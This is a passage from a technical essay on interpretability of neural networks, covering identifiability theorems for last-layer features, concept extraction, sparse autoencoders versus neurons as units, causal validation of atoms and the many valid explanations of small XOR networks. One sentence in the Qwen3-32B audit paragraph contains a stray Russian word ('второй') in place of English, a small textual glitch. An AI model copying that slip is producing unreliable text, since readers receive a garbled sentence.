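A language model's training also uses labels, since every next token is a label for the text before it. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show how much these labels reveal about the last layer. From the features z of that layer, a language model calculates the probability of the next token y as

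p(y | x) = exp(z·w(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(z·w(y′)),

where w(y) is a learned vector for each token. Suppose a second network, with features z′ and token vectors w′, makes the same predictions. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens A and B cancels the sum, so

(w(A) − w(B))·z = (w′(A) − w′(B))·z′.

If both layers have p coordinates, we can choose p pairs of tokens and get p such equations. If the difference vectors are linearly independent in both networks, we can solve these equations to get z′ = Mz, where M is the same invertible matrix for every input. This takes at least p + 1 tokens. The smallest GPT-2 model has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 coordinates.

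The theorem covers only the layer just before the output. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last layers were more closely linearly related than three earlier layers were. The theorem applies only loosely here, because the four models make different predictions and have layers of different sizes.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, drop the requirement that the tokens be varied enough. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds either in all networks with the same predictions or in none. For example, if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one of these networks, it is parallel in all of them. An invertible linear map keeps parallel lines parallel but can change angles, so the cosine between two concept directions may differ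 between networks that make the same predictions.

These theorems determine the features but not the concepts. If z = Gc in the first network, then z′ = MGc in the second, with the same c. This is true of every c that explains z, so if cat and car explain both networks, so do cat+car and cat−car. Choosing between them still requires an assumption about c, such as sparsity or independence. If the assumption holds for one network, it also holds for the other, because M changes the concept directions but not the concept values.

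### From predictions to discrete concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, relate the last layer directly to concepts. In their model, discrete concepts generate both the text so far, x, and the next token, y. They argue that

z ≈ A·ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists log p(c | x) for every combination c of concept values. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) builds a method for extracting concepts on this relation.

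As before, the result requires varied tokens. It also requires that x and y together almost determine the concepts, and that the tokens used in the proof be weak evidence about the concepts. Under a very strong version of this last condition, once we know x, replacing one of these tokens with another changes log p(c | x, y) by at most a small δ for every c. By Bayes' rule, the log odds between the two tokens given c are then within δ of their log odds given x. Since this holds for every x, the odds between the tokens are almost the same after any text. The features could then hardly vary unless the token vectors were close to linearly dependent. Liu and colleagues state in words that the condition covers only the concept values relevant to the text, which avoids this consequence but makes the condition less precise.

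Even if the relation holds, it does not determine which concepts are the right ones. With 27 binary concepts, ℓ(x) has 2²⁷ entries, about 134 million, so no layer has enough coordinates to invert A. Each entry also corresponds to a whole combination of concepts, so replacing "car" with "exactly one of cat and car", as in the example of the four clusters, only reorders ℓ(x), and the relation still holds.

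Liu and colleagues tested the theory on 27 binary concepts, using pairs of words that differ in only one concept. For each concept, they calculated the difference in activations between the paired words and trained a linear classifier. In the Llama 2 and Pythia models, each classifier's weights aligned mainly with the difference for its own concept, as the theory predicts. But both the differences and the classifiers came from the same words, so some agreement was likely anyway. Liu and colleagues also trained four kinds of SAE on Pythia models and looked for the unit that best matched each classifier's probabilities. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four kinds.

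Labels from several tasks can leave a similar ambiguity. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider tasks whose answers all depend linearly on the same few concepts. They prove that if the tasks are varied enough, the labels determine the subspace these concepts span, but determine the concepts themselves only up to a rotation within it. In Llama 3 8B, they copied activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one. Copying 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8 per cent of the lost accuracy, while copying the remaining dimensions restored none. This suggests that the subspace carries the information the model uses for the task, but the result would be the same for any choice of concept directions within it.

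### Labels that bring their own concepts

A method that uses labels may return concepts that come from the labels rather than the network. For example, a linear classifier on 4,096 coordinates can memorise any labelling of up to 4,097 activation vectors, unless the vectors happen to be affinely dependent. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control in which researchers assign random labels to words and check how well a classifier learns them. If the classifier learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its success with the real ones is little evidence about the concept.

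Memorisation disappears in the population setting. If we assign labels at random, the features have the same distribution P in every context, so comparing contexts gives no information about the concepts. A method that still seems to find concepts must rely on something other than this comparison.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies this idea to concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of labelled concepts from an image and then use them to predict the image's class. Shuffling the concept labels across images should have reduced accuracy to chance, which is 10 per cent on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. Two kinds of model fell to or near chance, but a third, which uses no human concept labels, remained almost as accurate as before. Its concept layer must have passed on information that was not part of the concepts' meaning. *In Defense of Information Leakage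 in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage, which it defines as a learned concept carrying more information about the class than the true concept does.

Informative labels can still favour the wrong concepts, a more basic problem that shuffling cannot detect. In the example with two Gaussian concepts, the calculation returned cat and car because the amount of cat varied more in the second context. Suppose another researcher chooses a second context in which cat+car has variance 4 and cat−car has variance 1, after scaling both to variance 1 in the first context. The same calculation now returns cat+car and cat−car, and the fit is again perfect. A perfect fit is always possible with two contexts because, for any two covariance matrices, some choice of directions makes the concepts uncorrelated in both.

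No pair of concepts is uncorrelated in all three contexts. Cat and car have a correlation of 0.6 in the new context, and cat+car and cat−car are correlated in the old one. The data therefore refute the assumption that one list of concepts is uncorrelated in every context, but they do not show which researcher chose the right context.

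## What the network's own computation adds

The feature distribution P doesn't describe what later layers do with the activation vectors. Suppose an activation vector z contains an amount c₁ of cat and c₂ of car. In one network, the next layer computes ReLU(c₁ − 1) and ReLU(c₂ − 1), which respond to a lot of cat and to a lot of car. In another, it computes ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − 1) and ReLU(c₁ − c₂ − 1). Both networks can have the same P at this layer, yet it seems natural to call cat and car the concepts of the first network, and cat+car and cat−car those of the second.

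The network's behaviour doesn't determine this choice. If we define s = c₁ + c₂ and t = c₁ − c₂, we can describe the first network equally exactly as computing ReLU((s + t)/2 − 1) and ReLU((s − t)/2 − 1). Interventions don't distinguish the two descriptions either, because every edit to s and t corresponds to an edit to c₁ and c₂ with the same effect on z. But the weights give a reason to prefer cat and car, because each unit depends on only one of them but on both s and t. Choosing concepts this way again assumes sparsity, though of connections instead of codes.

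### Which layers have preferred axes

For some layers, the architecture itself narrows the choice. Suppose one linear map A produces z and another linear map B reads it. For any invertible matrix M,

BAx = (BM⁻¹)(MA)x.

Replacing z with Mz therefore leaves the output unchanged, so the axes of such a layer are arbitrary, as we saw with word embeddings. The same is nearly true of a language model's residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. Many models divide the vector by its length before passing it to a block, so M can only rotate the vector and change its overall scale. But a rotation can still turn cat and car into cat+car and cat−car.

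Now put a ReLU between the two maps. We can change the basis before the ReLU and undo the change afterwards only if some matrix N satisfies

ReLU(Mv) = N·ReLU(v) for every v.

Write eⱼ for the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere.

1. For v = −eⱼ, the right-hand side is zero, so −Meⱼ has no positive entries. Hence M has no negative entries.
2. For v = eⱼ, the equation becomes Meⱼ = Neⱼ, so N = M.
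3. For v = eⱼ − t·eₖ with t > 0 and k ≠ j, ReLU(v) is eⱼ, so ReLU(Meⱼ − t·Meₖ) must equal Meⱼ. If some row of M had positive entries in both columns, the left-hand side would be smaller in that row.

Each row of M therefore has only one nonzero entry, and since M is invertible, it can only reorder the coordinates and rescale them by positive factors. We have already treated these changes as harmless. Many recent language models use neurons that multiply two numbers, a gate and a second linear function of the input. We can flip the sign of the second function and undo this in the output weights, so the sign of such a neuron's activation is also arbitrary.

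A preferred axis may not be a concept that people would recognise. Two neurons can compute 2c₁ + c₂ and c₁ + 2c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are non-negative amounts of cat and car, as the SAE encoder did in an earlier example, and the next layer can still recover both amounts. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this among three ways a neuron can respond to several things without superposition. The others are nonlinear codes and representations that don't break down into features at all. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that, in the image classifier AlexNet, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did.

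### The late-2026 case for neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. It revisits a standard illustration of superposition, in which a car feature in the vision model InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit, now points out that no later neuron uses that combination. When Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions replaced with separate neurons for specific cars.

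Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 per cent of these had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. The essay warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. It adds that the второй choice doesn't matter much, but it does for our question. A neuron for "car" and a neuron for "car or lorry" can both have one main job, so we can't use the audits to decide which is the right unit. The audits also don't establish that only neurons would pass, since Bricken and colleagues could label many SAE atoms too.

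Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more direct tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. The model sends each token through a few of its many small feedforward blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each token raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped each neuron's activations by these roles. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

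AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. In another test, a model guessed the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these guesses undid 73 per cent of the reversible damage from removing the neuron. The 95 per cent figure comes from an easy test, which compared activating passages with random text. A description like "Colorado" will separate most passages about Colorado from random ones, but passages about Utah would better test whether the neuron responds to Colorado or to western states in general.

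The sparsity result bears more directly on uniqueness. If the weak activations were exactly zero and the others varied enough, the theorem of Cohen and Gillis would imply that the neuron axes are the only dictionary of that size with such sparse codes, up to order and scale. But the weak activations aren't zero, so the theorem applies at most to the vectors with those activations set to zero, much as guarantees for SAEs apply to reconstructions. It also doesn't cover larger dictionaries, which might give even sparser codes.

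Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study what neurons add to the residual stream. A given neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, which a tool called the J-lens translates into words. The J-lens averages the effect of small changes at a layer over many positions in text, some of which add a lot of noise (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. A fact was spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to it.

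One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when a prompt is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John, so looking at the output clearly helps. But whether the neuron represents one concept or two depends on whether we mean the name or what it refers to. The J-lens is biased towards the name because its output is words, and it may miss concepts that no single word expresses. The 1 per cent figure therefore depends partly on the tool's vocabulary.

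### What remains for learned dictionaries

Defenders of SAEs can accept much of this and reply that the residual stream still needs a dictionary. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) similarly expects compression in the residual stream, where the need for it is greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice, so this isn't an endorsement of SAEs.

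Neurons provide a dictionary for the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, and each neuron writes along one direction, which gives 458,752 directions in 4,096 dimensions. Each neuron's activation is the weight of its direction on a given input, so the weights don't have to be inferred from z, which removes the ambiguity of codes in an overcomplete dictionary. But the neurons account for only part of the residual stream, because the attention blocks also write to it.

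The list of active neurons is also long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the reply by inneratom-ai (2026), reports how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is an average of about 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers, whereas the TopK SAEs described earlier use between 32 and 128 atoms. The comparison is rough because SAEs reconstruct z with larger errors and nobody tested them against the same limit on loss. According to the reply, Tigges and colleagues left out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule, instead of 7.8 per cent.

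Both approaches depend on the text that researchers sample, as testingthewaters (2026) points out for the neuron studies in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Both also tend to assume that a direction has one meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Later layers can therefore treat different amounts along one direction as different instructions. The result doesn't show that the network normally uses such directions, because Hewitt trained this vector specifically to have that effect.

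The choice may matter less in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering models through neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, though neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Removing an atom and watching the output

The rest of the network can also help us check SAE atoms. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network to compress 32 known concepts into eight dimensions and rebuild them. The network kept 22 of them. Bal then trained 128-atom SAEs on the compressed vectors and matched each of the 22 concepts to the atom with the highest absolute cosine. A cosine of at least 0.90 counted as recovery. For the causal test, Bal presented a concept alone, set the matched atom's weight to zero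 and measured the change in the network's output.

In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 best matches (77 per cent) failed the causal test. The abstract reports this as up to 77 per cent of the concepts that passed the cosine test, but only one of the 17 had reached a cosine of 0.90. In each case, the atom was never active when its concept was present, so removing it changed nothing. When Bal retrained the SAEs with a more reproducible procedure, 18 matches in the poor SAE passed the cosine test, and three of those (17 per cent) failed the causal test. In a good SAE, two of 22 failed.

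All five of these later failures occurred because the network had stored two concepts in opposite directions and the matched atom was active for only one of them. A comparison that kept the sign of the cosine would have rejected the match. The atom could still steer the other concept when Bal gave it a negative weight, and this changed the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. An atom's direction can therefore be right for editing a concept even if its weight is useless for detecting it.

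The study is small, with two SAEs and one random seed for each in the final runs. In a first test on GPT-2 Small, with a lower threshold of 0.5, seven of 83 concepts passed, but the atom matched to one of them was never active when the concept was present. Tests like these are good at catching false matches, but an atom can pass without representing the right concept. For example, removing a cat+car atom while the network processes a picture of a cat would also change the output.

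### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's complete behaviour and internal workings would determine a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search exhaustively for explanations.

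Eighty-five parts of the network, called circuits, computed XOR perfectly on their own. An interpretation of a circuit assigned each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and was valid if the gates agreed with the activations. On average, a circuit had about 536 valid interpretations.

A simpler network with one hidden layer shows how this can happen even when the neurons are fixed:

| Inputs | h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | h₃ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | Output: (1 + h₁ − 3h₂ − h₃)/2 |
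|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron h₁ has three levels. If we count 1 and 2 as "on", it computes OR, but if we count only 2 as "on", it computes AND. Both readings are compatible with the output, because h₂ and h₃ already determine it. Only the meaning of the values along the axes is in dispute here, not the axes themselves.

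Interventions provide a stricter test. Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each proposed match by copying the neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 matches that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

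As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to locate an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one way to locate an algorithm. Preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This gives some hope for language models, since they learn many tasks together.

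These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large models may behave differently. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each. Their results concern explanations of one behaviour at a time, whereas the neuron studies cover what a neuron does across a wide range of text. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, and neurons can be good units of description even if several algorithms built from them explain a given behaviour.

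A later paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For cat and car, that would mean running the same interventions on cat+car and cat−car, and reporting how accurately and simply each pair predicts the output.
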